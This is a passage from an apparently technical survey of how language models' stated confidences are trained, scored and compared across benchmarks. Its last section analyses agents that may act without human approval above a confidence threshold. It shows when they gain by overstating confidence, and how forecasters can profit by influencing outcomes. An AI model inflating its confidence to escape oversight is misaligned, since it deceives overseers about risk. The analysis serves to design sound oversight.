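where π₀(q) is the starting model's probability of writing q. The penalty therefore preserves habitual numbers however long training lasts. In the earlier example, where the model starts by writing 0.95 in 99% of its responses and p is 0.4, the best policy with β = 0.1 still writes 0.95 about 83% of the time. With β = 0.01 it almost never does. Bereket and Leskovec used a weight of 0.001 in the gene experiment with every method, and three of the four methods gave calibrated reports, so the penalty is unlikely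 to explain the failure of the fourth. They did not test other weights.

### Accuracy and confidence in the same parameters

The parameters that produce an answer also produce the confidence in it, so training one can disturb the other. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration when a model is overconfident. If its more confident responses are also more often right, reinforcing right responses raises average confidence, while reducing average confidence makes those responses less likely. They offer a proof that the gradients for the two aims point in opposing directions in that case.

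The proof treats accuracy as fixed when it derives the calibration gradient. In real training, getting more answers right also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. If the calibration loss is the square of that gap and this effect is included, accuracy and calibration conflict only when the covariance between confidence and correctness exceeds the variance of correctness. When half the answers are right, that variance is 0.25. If the stated confidences have a standard deviation of 0.1, the covariance can be at most 0.05. A model that states a few similar confidences is therefore far from the conflict, and the proposition does not show that accuracy and calibration must compete.

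The experiments are better evidence that they sometimes do. Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), separates the two aims. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. Training applies a correctness reward only to the tokens before the marker and a confidence reward only to those after it. The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B on five sets of mathematics problems.

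| Training | Accuracy | ECE of the stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, no confidence requested | 60.4% | – |
| Correctness only, confidence requested | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO's accuracy is 4.3 points above RLCR's, with a similar ECE. Conflicting gradients may not account for all of that difference, because the correctness-only model also lost three points when the prompt merely asked it to add a confidence.

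Other groups did not find the same loss of accuracy. On mathematics, Damani and colleagues' RLCR model scored within 0.2 points of correctness-only training. When Wang and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3-8B, RLCR got 65.3% of the mathematics problems right, DCPO 64.7% and correctness-only training 64.2%. DCPO had a lower ECE than RLCR on mathematics (0.122 against 0.145) but a higher one on other subjects (0.324 against 0.312). The conflict evidently depends on the details of training, so separating the rewards is a sensible precaution but has not been proven necessary.

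DCPO's confidence reward is also flawed as a scoring rule. It is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, which Tan and colleagues point out is not a proper score. The target is halfway between the group's accuracy and the response's own outcome. On a question with 70% accuracy, the target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. A model that cannot tell which of its answers are right does best by reporting the median target, 0.85. Squaring the difference would make the mean target, 0.7, the best report. The low ECE in the table shows that an improper reward can still improve a badly calibrated model, at least in 120 training steps.

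### Wrong labels

A grader, which may be a program or another model, can make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Suppose that it passes 5% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. The chance that an answer passes is then

0.9p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.85p.

At p = 0.8 this is 0.73, so the best report is 0.73. The model learns to predict the grader's verdict. With these error rates, the best report is too high when p is below one third and too low when p is above it, and it never exceeds 0.90, even for an answer that is certainly right.

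Testing the model with the same grader will not reveal the problem, because the grader will pass 73% of the answers with a stated confidence of 0.73, and the ECE will be zero. Some definitions make this dependence on the grader explicit. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) defines a model's success probability as the chance that a grader marks its answer as correct.

If the developer knows the two error rates, they can correct a report by subtracting 0.05 and dividing by 0.85, which turns 0.73 back into 0.8. They can instead apply the same formula to the grader's verdicts before training, so that a pass counts as 1.118 and a fail as −0.059. These corrected labels average p, so the average squared difference between q and the label is lowest at q = p.

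Both corrections assume the same error rates for every kind of answer. A grader that compares text with a reference answer may fail many right answers in history, where wording varies, but hardly any in arithmetic. A single formula would then leave the history confidences too low and raise the arithmetic ones too far. Grading errors can also change which answers the model gives. If the grader passes 60% of a certain kind of persuasive wrong answer, a correctness reward favours such answers over honest attempts with a 50% chance of being right, and the model will learn to give them a confidence of 0.6.

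*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a weaker but better-calibrated model to correct a stronger one when labels are missing. In its example, the strong model gives an investment a 10% chance of doubling in half the cases and 70% in the other half, an average of 40%. The weak model always gives 50% and is calibrated, so the true average is 50% and the strong model's average is too low. Under the Brier score, the smallest adjustment that brings the strong model's average to 50% raises its forecasts to 20% and 80%. This improves the expected Brier score by 0.01 whatever the true probabilities in the two halves, provided they average 50%.

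The method cut ECE by more than 40% on common multiple-choice tests when applied to three families of 8-billion-parameter models. The weak models were the versions from before instruction training, which are often less accurate but better calibrated. The guarantee depends on the weak model's calibration, and confirming that requires some trustworthy labels. Kong and colleagues show how the guaranteed improvement shrinks as the weak model's calibration gets worse.

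### What is the confidence about?

"I am 60% confident" can mean that this response has a 60% chance of being right, or that the model gets this question right on 60% of attempts. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call calibration in the first sense "response calibration" and in the second sense "capability calibration". The two probabilities can differ widely. For example, a model that solves a problem on 60% of attempts may notice a mistake in its latest answer and have good reason to give that answer only a 10% chance of being right.

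The confidence that earns the best expected Brier score depends on when the model states it. Before the model answers, the best report is its success rate on the question. Afterwards, the best report also uses whatever the reasoning and the answer reveal. A developer can therefore change the target by moving the confidence from one end of the response to the other, and the score does not show which target was intended.

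Success rates are more useful than the correctness of a single response for deciding how many attempts to make. If a model's success rate on a question is 0.3 and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of four is right is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 0.76. Knowing for certain that one past attempt failed is much less informative. Yang and colleagues tested this on MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, using different confidences to predict whether at least one of 64 attempts would succeed. Perfect knowledge of whether a single response was right gave a mean squared error of 0.154, while an imperfect probe trained on success rates gave 0.013.

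Some training targets mix the two meanings. In CalibSFT, each target combines the question's success rate with whether the response was right. Wang and colleagues show that the average target for a particular response is about 0.51 times its chance of being right plus 0.49 times the question's success rate. If the response has a 0.9 chance of being right and the question's success rate is 0.6, the average target is about 0.75, which is wrong under either meaning. They accept this bias because the mixed target is much less noisy than a right-or-wrong label.

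Confidence before an answer also depends on the evidence so far. A physician may have a 30% chance of diagnosing a patient correctly from the history alone and a 90% chance after blood tests. A model that reports 0.6 in both situations is calibrated if the two are equally common, but its confidence gives no reason to order the tests. Li, Shung and Stadie therefore require that when the evidence changes, confidence changes by as much as the chance of success.

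Their method, SuffiCE, shows a model many subsets of the evidence for the same problem and samples several answers from each. A prompt then asks the model to choose between answering and seeking more information. The confidence is the probability the model gives to answering, divided by the total probability it gives to the two options. Training on the log score fits this confidence to the measured success rate. On hospital cases, SuffiCE lowered the Brier score of Kimi K2.6, a large open model, from 0.219 to 0.105. Rescaling the original confidences with a fitted curve alone lowered it to 0.124. The clearer gain was in discrimination, which rescaling does not change. AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.84 with SuffiCE. Training on complete evidence alone gave worse results on every measure.

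### An agent's confidence at each step

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, for example by running searches or using software. At each step it could report the chance that the current step is right, or the chance that the whole task will succeed. Calibrated confidences for the individual steps are not enough to determine the chance that the whole task succeeds. Suppose a task has two steps and each goes right in 80% of runs. A confidence of 0.8 at each step is then calibrated, but the share of runs without errors depends on how often both steps fail in the same run. It is 80% if the same runs fail at both steps, 64% if the errors are independent, and 60% if no run fails at both.

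Raghu and colleagues propose a score for the second kind of report, the Trajectory Proper Score. Let q(t) be the stated chance of eventual success at step t, and let y be the final outcome. As a loss, the score is

the sum over steps t of w(t) × S(q(t), y),

where S is any strictly proper rule and the weights w(t) are positive and fixed in advance. At each step, the expected value of S is lowest when q(t) equals the chance of success given everything that has happened so far. The weighted sum is therefore lowest only when every report is honest. The steps can depend on one another in any way, and an honest confidence may rise after a useful search and fall after a mistake.

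Simpler scores first reduce the confidences stated during a run to one number. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) takes the last, the lowest or the average, and then computes ECE or the Brier score. Scoring only the last report gives the agent no reason to report the earlier ones accurately. Scoring the average can reward false reports. An agent whose chance of success goes from 0.5 to 0.7 would average 0.6 if it reported honestly. It can expect a better score by stating 0.9 at the second step, which brings the average to 0.7.

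The condition that the weights are fixed in advance needs care. By default, Raghu and colleagues use weights that decline steadily over the run and add up to 1, so the weight of the first step depends on how long the run turns out to be. It is 2/3 in a run of two steps and 0.4 in a run of four. Suppose that half of all runs succeed after two steps and the other half fail after four. The best first report is then

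(0.5 × 2/3) / (0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.625,

although the chance of success is 0.5. The theorem itself covers only runs of a fixed length. Giving each step a weight that depends only on its number, and scoring the steps that actually occur, removes the distortion.

They tested the score on 201 customer-service tasks from Tau2-Bench, using the open model Gemma 4 31B. Rescaling the agent's written confidences hardly changed AUROC but improved the average log score by 5.67. The original confidences scored far worse than a baseline that stated the overall success rate at every step, and the rescaled ones scored only 0.008 better than that baseline. The written numbers therefore contained almost no information about which tasks would succeed. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, reached a similar conclusion with four models and tasks of up to 50 steps.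 Agents' stated confidences did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and pooling all the steps hid overconfidence late in the runs.

Runs that hit a step limit also create a labelling problem. Raghu and colleagues analysed 308 runs on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 145 of them reached the limit without an outcome. Leaving these out biases the test toward easier tasks, because the finished runs averaged about 10 steps and the unfinished ones 30. Counting them as failures changes the question from whether the agent will ever succeed to whether it will succeed before the limit. If an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in time and a further 20% chance of succeeding later, the best confidence to report falls from 0.7 to 0.5.

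Which figure is right depends on whether users will stop the agent at the same point. For a developer who wants the chance of eventual success, Raghu and colleagues suggest estimating it by running many continuations from the stopping point. If 40% of those succeed, each confidence report from the unfinished run gets 0.4 times its score for success plus 0.6 times its score for failure. This works only when the reason for stopping is unrelated to how the run was going. Raghu and colleagues excluded another 192 runs that ended because the agent produced malformed output, which is probably more common in runs that were already failing.

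### Finding the cause

A developer can often locate the fault by replacing each stated confidence with the share of answers at that confidence that the grader passed, then recomputing the reward on the same answers. If the average reward rises, the optimiser failed to find better reports that were available under the same rule and labels. If it falls, the rule is suspect. Under DCPO's reward, for instance, changing 0.85 to the correct 0.7 in the earlier example would lower the reward, because the average error would rise from 0.15 to 0.21.

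This check finds only miscalibration. A model that always writes its overall accuracy would pass, so the developer should also train a classifier on the same answers. If the classifier has a clearly better Brier score, usable information was available and the model did not learn to report it. Habitual numbers are then a likely cause, and counting the distinct values in the model's responses will help to confirm it. (Such repeated values also produce ties that complicate comparisons between models.)

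Confidences that match the grader's verdicts may still differ from how often the answers are actually right. Experts can check this by regrading a random sample. With the error rates above, they would find that about 80% of the answers given a confidence of 0.73 are right. If the confidences also match the experts' grades but still mislead users, the developer should check what the prompt asked for, when the model stated the number and what counted as success.

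## How should the confidences of different models be compared?

A Brier score of 0.165 may be excellent or terrible, depending on the questions. Nobody could score that well on fair coin tosses except by luck, because an honest report of 0.5 scores 0.25. The same 0.165 would be terrible on events that happen 2% of the time, where always stating 0.02 would score about 0.02.

### Skill scores and baselines

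In the forecasting study by Turtel and colleagues, always stating the event rate of 28.5% would have scored 0.204. A skill score gives the share of such a baseline's penalty that a model removes:

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score)/(baseline's Brier score).

Perfect foresight has a skill of 1, the baseline has 0, and anything worse than the baseline has negative skill. The untrained model's score of 0.186 corresponds to a skill of about 9%, and the Brier-trained model's 0.165 to about 19%. Training therefore roughly doubled the skill, which is hard to see from a fall of 0.021 in the raw score.

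The percentage depends on the baseline. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, measure improvement over always saying 50%, which scores 0.25 on any set of questions. On that scale the same two models have skills of 26% and 34%, but always stating a probability of 0.285 gives a skill of 18%. Much of the apparent skill therefore comes from knowing that most of the events asked about do not happen.

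The figure of 28.5% was also known only after the events. This makes no practical difference here, because the event rate in the training questions was 27.0%, and always stating 0.27 would also have scored 0.204.

Calculating the baseline in hindsight distorts forecasts if a developer trains or pays forecasters on the skill score and the outcomes tend to move together. Suppose forecasters must predict whether each of many companies will fail. Half will fail in a recession and a tenth will fail otherwise, and the two cases are equally likely, so the honest report for each company is 0.3. A baseline that always states the observed frequency scores 0.25 in a recession and 0.09 otherwise. Dividing by the baseline's score therefore makes errors count almost three times as much when there is no recession, and a forecaster maximizes its expected skill score by reporting 0.21 instead of 0.3. GRPO's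 division by the standard deviation distorts forecasts in a similar way.

To prevent this, the developer has to divide by a fixed number, such as 0.25, or subtract the baseline's score instead. Subtraction is safe because the model's report does not affect the amount subtracted. Fixing only the baseline's forecasts in advance is not enough, because the score of a constant forecast of 0.3 still depends on what happens. Any baseline gives the same ranking when finished models are compared on the same questions, but evaluators should still name it beforehand so that they cannot pick a flattering one.

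### Different questions and missing reports

*An IRT forecasting model* points out that a forecaster can get a better average score by choosing easier events. Bastani and colleagues faced this problem on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, because new models answer different questions from old ones. For questions taken from prediction markets, they subtract the market's Brier score from the model's. If the model gave an event a probability of 0.8, the market gave it 0.6, and the event happened, the model's adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.16, or −0.12. For questions generated from economic and other data, they estimate each question's difficulty from the scores of all the forecasters who answered it.

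*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark, reports that in simulations by the benchmark's developers, adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true ability, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores. But Dominus also found that when the market's score worsens, the average forecaster's worsens by only about two thirds as much, so subtracting the market's full score favors forecasters who happened to get hard questions.

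Skipping questions has the same effect as choosing them. Suppose a model's expected Brier score is 0.09 on 80 easy questions and 0.25 on 20 hard ones, for an average of 0.122. If evaluators drop missing reports, the model can improve its average to 0.09 by skipping the hard questions. ForecastBench fills missing forecasts with 0.5 and lists a model on its leaderboard only if it answered 95% of the questions. A filled forecast always scores 0.25, and an honest one never has a worse expected score, so a model can't improve its expected score by skipping questions it could answer honestly.

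During training, Turtel and colleagues penalized output with no readable probability at least as heavily as the worst valid forecast. That is sensible for teaching a format, but in a comparison of finished models, a penalty of 1 for 1% of responses would add 0.01 to the Brier score, which is as large as the gap between many good systems. It is better to report the rate of unreadable output separately. In Turtel and colleagues' test results, that rate never exceeded 0.27%.

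When a model refuses to answer, assigning a confidence of 0.5 makes little sense, because there is no answer to be confident about. Counting the refusal as a wrong answer with zero confidence would be worse, because a model that refused every question would get a perfect Brier score. Evaluators need to report how many questions each model answered and count refusals against accuracy.

### When each model gives its own answers

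Unlike two forecasters who state a probability for the same event, two models that answer a quiz are predicting different outcomes, because each predicts whether its own answer is right. A weaker model can therefore have the better Brier score if its mistakes are easy to predict.

Suppose Model C has an 80% chance of being right on every question and always reports 80% confidence. Model D has a 95% chance on half of the questions and a 5% chance on the other half, and reports the correct chance for each question.

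| Measure | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.0475 |
| Brier score if it always stated its own accuracy | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy minus Brier score | 0.64 | 0.45 |

Model D has a much better Brier score although it gets far fewer questions right. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a user gains one point for each right answer they accept, loses L points for each wrong one, and scores zero for any answer they ignore. On 100 questions, the user earns 80 − 20L by accepting all of Model C's answers, and 47.5 − 2.5L by accepting only the confident half of Model D's. With L = 1 the totals are 60 and 45, and with L = 3 they are 20 and 40. Model D becomes the better choice when L is more than about 1.9.

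The last row of the table is accuracy minus the Brier score, which is the average of the reward used in RLCR. If a user accepts answers with confidence above t, gaining 1 − t from each right one and losing t from each wrong one, then the gain per question, averaged over all values of t from 0 to 1, is exactly half this difference. It is a reasonable single figure if nobody knows who the users will be, but it would mislead someone for whom mistakes are especially harmful.

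A fair report therefore gives accuracy, the Brier score, and the Brier score the model would have got by always stating its own accuracy as its confidence. Model C's two Brier scores are equal, which shows that its confidences don't indicate which answers are right. AUROC also helps, because it measures how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) also gives the Brier score and ECE after temperature scaling. A large improvement from scaling means the confidences were informative but on the wrong scale, which a developer with some labelled answers can easily fix.

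Accuracy distorts comparisons of calibration error too. If two models report 95% confidence in every answer and are right 90% and 60% of the time, their ECEs are 0.05 and 0.35, even though both give right and wrong answers the same confidence. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.67 between calibration error and accuracy across the main model families and benchmarks. So a drop in ECE from one generation of models to the next may just reflect higher accuracy.

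Evaluators can isolate the ability to judge answers by giving both models the same set of answers and asking how likely each answer is to be right. Both models are then scored on the same outcomes, so their Brier scores are directly comparable. This does not test how well a model judges its own answers, which may be what users care about.

### Models that state only a few numbers

Language models often report the same few confidence values, which can distort a comparison even when the data are sound. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked the open model Qwen3-32B to label 872 film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. The model used only eight distinct values, and more than half of its reports were exactly 95%.

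This leaves users with few thresholds to choose from. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of the labels gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. The next available threshold rejected 39.7%, so a user who needed 98% accuracy had to reject another 16.1% of the labels.

The usual summary of this trade-off is the area under the accuracy–rejection curve (AUARC). The curve shows the accuracy of the remaining answers as the user rejects more of the least confident ones, and by convention it ends at 100% accuracy when nothing remains. With few distinct confidences, the curve has only a few real points, and evaluators must decide how to connect them. A straight line shows accuracy rising gradually, although no threshold achieves the values in between. A step keeps accuracy at its last attainable level until the next real point.

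How the points on the curve are joined can change the area a lot. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states the same confidence has a curve with only two points, 60% accuracy with nothing rejected and 100% with everything rejected. Joining them with a straight line gives an area of 0.8, while a step gives 0.6, even though the model's answers and confidences are the same in both cases.

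The table shows how this affected five methods on Qwen3-32B, averaged over four classification datasets. Consistency sampling asks for the label four times and uses the share of responses that agree as the confidence. Top-2 asks for two guesses and a confidence for each.

| Method | AUARC, straight lines (rank) | AUARC, steps (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency sampling | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) |
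| One written confidence | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) |
| Top-2 | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) |
| Average of four written confidences | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) |

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, consistency sampling fell from first place to last of four methods because four samples allow very few distinct confidences. Token probabilities vary continuously, so their score did not change. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend always using steps. The Brier score avoids the problem because it needs no curve.

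They also show how to get finer confidences from the same response. When a model writes "95", it has assigned a probability to every digit it could have written in each position. Their method multiplies the average tens digit by ten and adds the average units digit, with both averages weighted by these probabilities. If the model gave the tens digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the units digit an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0, the confidence is 87 + 4, or 91.

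On the film reviews, this method produced 630 distinct confidence values instead of eight, and a user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the labels. Across the four datasets, AUARC rose from 0.713 to 0.736, about the same as averaging four written confidences, with a quarter of the computation. But calibration barely improved, with ECE falling only from 0.235 to 0.234.

It also treats the two digits as independent, a flaw that Merdjanovska and colleagues acknowledge. A model that gives 89 and 90 equal probability and writes 90 would get 85 + 0, or 85. The method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

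### How many questions does a comparison need?

The differences in score between good systems are small compared with the effect of chance in the outcomes. If two systems answer the same questions, most of that chance affects both alike, so evaluators should average the difference in score on each question instead of comparing two separate averages.

Suppose every event has a 70% chance of happening, and one model always reports 0.7 while another always reports 0.8. The first model's expected Brier score is better by 0.01. If both models answer the same questions, it takes about 340 questions for that difference to reach twice its standard error. If they answer different questions, it takes about 4,400 for each model.

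*Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), from FutureSearch, a company that sells a forecasting agent, compares agents on events that have already happened. The agents use a search engine that returns only documents from before a cutoff date. Their score combines the Brier score with a similar measure for numerical forecasts. FutureSearch's own agent led Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.010 on 1,810 shared questions, with an interval of about ±0.003. Claude Opus 4.8 at a slightly lower setting and Claude Fable 5 differed by only 0.0005. Halving an interval takes four times as many questions, so separating those two would take roughly 65,000 questions if their scores vary as much as those in the first comparison.

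The software around a model can matter as much as the model. GPT-5.5 improved by 0.009, at about four times the cost, when FutureSearch replaced its own research program with OpenAI's. The equivalent change made no significant difference to Claude Opus 4.8 at the same level of effort.

Several forecasts of one event share an outcome, so they do not count as separate questions. Turtel and colleagues had 4,825 forecasts, five for each of 965 events. To get their intervals, they drew 965 events at random with replacement, kept all five forecasts for each, recomputed the difference between models, and repeated this 2,000 times. Related events, such as several results in one election, also need to be drawn as a group.

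### Current scores on forecasts

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its main measure is the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

(1 − √(average Brier score)) × 100%.

Always saying 50% gives an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%.

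The Brier Index is not proper. Kučinskas and colleagues first described it as strictly proper but withdrew the claim in March 2026 after readers objected. On a single question, the square root turns the squared error back into the absolute error, which rewards false certainty. This distortion shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. If ten independent events each have a 70% chance, a forecaster who gives them all the same probability does best by saying about 72%. ForecastBench uses hundreds of questions and takes the square root only after averaging, so the index ranks forecasters in the same order as the adjusted Brier score.

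In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and about 0.15 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The data therefore cannot rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing it. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from the AI systems. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had already objected that this makes the comparison an extrapolation. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the comparison, but the institute lists the same caveat and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

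The market price is a harder baseline to beat than 50%. On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the price from ten days before the deadline. Dominus calculated that in August 2026 submitting that price unchanged would have scored 70.9 on the index. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. The benchmark's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by copying it.

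Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market, and 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters did before the correction. Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price that forecasters saw, but the calculation uses the price on the deadline, which was more accurate and therefore harder to beat.

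Index scores from different dates are not comparable. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The score fell because the benchmark had added harder questions, and the conversion to the index uses the average difficulty of the whole pool.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares teams of professional forecasters and AI systems on the same questions. Its head-to-head score is one side's log score minus the other's, and it is proper because neither side controls the other's log score. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points and clearly significant.

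### Current scores on answers

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* asks models 2,500 very difficult academic questions, and its leaderboard publishes a calibration error for nearly every model. Each model gives an answer and a confidence, and another model marks the answer. The published figure is the root-mean-square calibration error, in percentage points. It is the square root of a binned squared calibration error and, like ECE, is not proper.

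In November 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard got 54.8% of the questions right, with a calibration error of 39. Two others had almost the same accuracy as each other, 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51. The table gives some of the results with the model names from Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*, which dates from May. The last column shows roughly what the error would be if the model reported 100% confidence in every answer.

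| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |

Gemini's confidences were hardly better calibrated than if it had claimed certainty on every answer. GPT-5.4 Pro was much better calibrated, though slightly less accurate. When the benchmark first appeared, models typically had calibration errors above 80 and accuracy below 10%. Calibration error has fallen since then partly because models are right more often, which leaves less room for overconfidence.

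The way the questions were chosen also exaggerates overconfidence. Contributors could submit a question only if several leading models of the time failed it (or did no better than chance, for multiple choice). Even a model that was perfectly calibrated on academic questions in general would look overconfident on the ones it had got wrong. Newer models weren't used to select the questions, but the selection will also make them look more overconfident to the extent that they make the same mistakes. Scale Labs already has a confidence and a verdict for each answer, so it could publish Brier scores from the same runs, which would at least show whether a low calibration error came from informative confidences or from giving the same confidence for every answer.

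## Does a proper score still reward honesty when the report has other consequences?

A proper score makes honest reporting the best strategy only if the reporter cares only about the expected score and the report doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy's 1956 paper stated the second condition explicitly. Most later work relies on it as well. A deployed model can violate both conditions, because its stated confidence may determine whether it is allowed to act, and people may change their plans after reading its forecast.

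### A bonus for high confidence

Suppose an AI agent may act without human approval whenever it states a confidence of at least 0.9, and its reward includes a bonus of B each time it does so. If its success probability is 0.7, an honest report earns no bonus. Stating 0.9 earns B but worsens the expected Brier score by 0.2², or 0.04. Going above 0.9 would only add to the penalty. Overstating its confidence therefore increases the agent's expected reward when B exceeds 0.04.

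For a threshold t and a bonus B, an agent with success probability p below t gains by raising its report to t when B > (t − p)², that is, when p is less than √B below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a bonus of 0.01 rewards exaggeration when p is between 0.8 and 0.9, and a bonus of 0.25 rewards it when p is between 0.4 and 0.9. Giving the Brier score more weight narrows this range but never removes it, since reporting 0.9 instead of 0.89 raises the expected penalty by only 0.0001 before weighting.

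*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about this conflict. It considers an agent with three aims: choosing the most useful action, reporting that action's true success probability, and getting approval every time. No agent can fully achieve all three if some of the most useful actions have success probabilities below the approval threshold, because an honest report on such an action also falls below the threshold and the agent doesn't get approval. The agent can still achieve any two of the aims by asking for permission, overstating its confidence, or (where one exists) choosing a safer and less useful action.

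"Impossibility" makes this sound worse than it is. An overseer who sets a threshold of 0.9 wants to stop actions with a 70% chance of success, so the lost autonomy is intended. The incentive to overstate is the real problem, and it arises because approval in this model never costs the agent anything, even when the action fails. Suppose instead that the agent gained 0.1 from each approved action that succeeded and lost 0.9 from each one that failed. Acting with p = 0.7 would then lose 0.2 on average, and the agent would have no reason to overstate. (These are the stakes of a user with a threshold of 0.9, whose loss is itself a proper score.)

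An overseer who knows the size of the bonus can also compensate for it by raising the approval threshold. With B = 0.04, an overseer willing to approve any action with p of at least 0.7 can set the threshold at 0.9. Agents with p between 0.7 and 0.9 will all report 0.9, and those with p below 0.7 will do better by reporting honestly. The overseer then approves the right actions, but can't tell from the reports whether p was 0.7 or 0.9. Lovén and colleagues prove that this works if the bonus is the same for every task and small enough. A bonus of 0.04 is too large for an overseer who requires p of at least 0.9, because the threshold would have to be 1.1 and a probability can't exceed 1.

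The experimental evidence is limited. Lovén and colleagues took three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, sampled up to 32 responses to each of 100 tasks, and kept the response with the best combination of Brier score and bonus. On Qwen2.5-7B, the largest bonus worsened the average Brier score of the chosen responses by 41% compared with no bonus. On hard tasks with a threshold of 0.7, about 66% of the responses chosen under a bonus had confidences between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% without selection.

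But the experimenters picked these responses with a formula that rewarded clearing the threshold, so it's hardly surprising that the responses cleared it. The experimenters used average token probabilities as the confidences because the written ones were almost all 100%. Lovén and colleagues didn't train a model, and they leave open whether training would have the same effect. During training, a model that only writes numbers close to 0.7 might never receive a bonus that starts at 0.9, and so might not learn to write higher numbers. If a model already usually writes 0.95, the bonus would only have to keep it above the threshold.

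Their most practical remedy is to take the confidence estimate from a separate critic, trained only on the proper score, so that approval doesn't affect its reward. The critic needs the same information as the agent and must be accurate near the threshold. An error of 0.05 adds only 0.0025 to the expected Brier score, but it can reverse the decision on any task within 0.05 of the threshold.

### Forecasts that change the event

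A published forecast of a bank run may lead customers to withdraw their money, and a crime forecast may change where the police patrol. Suppose that forecasting an event with probability q makes its actual probability 0.2 + 0.7q. The forecast is accurate only at q = 2/3, where it equals the probability it produces.

| Forecast (q) | Resulting probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
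| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

The accurate forecast scores worse than a forecast of 0 or 1. By the Brier identity, stating 1 adds 0.01 for inaccuracy but cuts the part of the penalty due to uncertainty from 0.222 to 0.09. Forecasts of predictable events score better, so a forecaster who can influence the event can gain by making it more predictable.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that strictly proper rules usually fail to reward accurate forecasts when the forecast influences the outcome. For every such rule, the paper constructs situations where exactly one forecast is accurate but another scores better. It also proves that if the form of the influence is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, an accurate forecast strictly between 0 and 1 almost never scores best.

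The size of the error depends on the amount of influence. Let s be the change in the event's probability per unit change in the forecast, which is 0.7 in the example. Under the Brier score, whenever the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, it differs from the resulting probability by

s × (q − ½).

When a forecast has only a weak influence on the event, that influence distorts the best forecast only slightly. If the event's probability were 0.63 + 0.1q, where q is the forecast, the accurate forecast would be 0.7. The forecast with the best expected score would be 0.725, which would make the probability 0.7025.

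The direction of the error can matter more than its size. When a warning leads people to take precautions, s is negative. The best-scoring forecast then overstates an unlikely harm, which makes it even less likely. It understates a likely harm, which discourages precautions and makes the harm even more likely.

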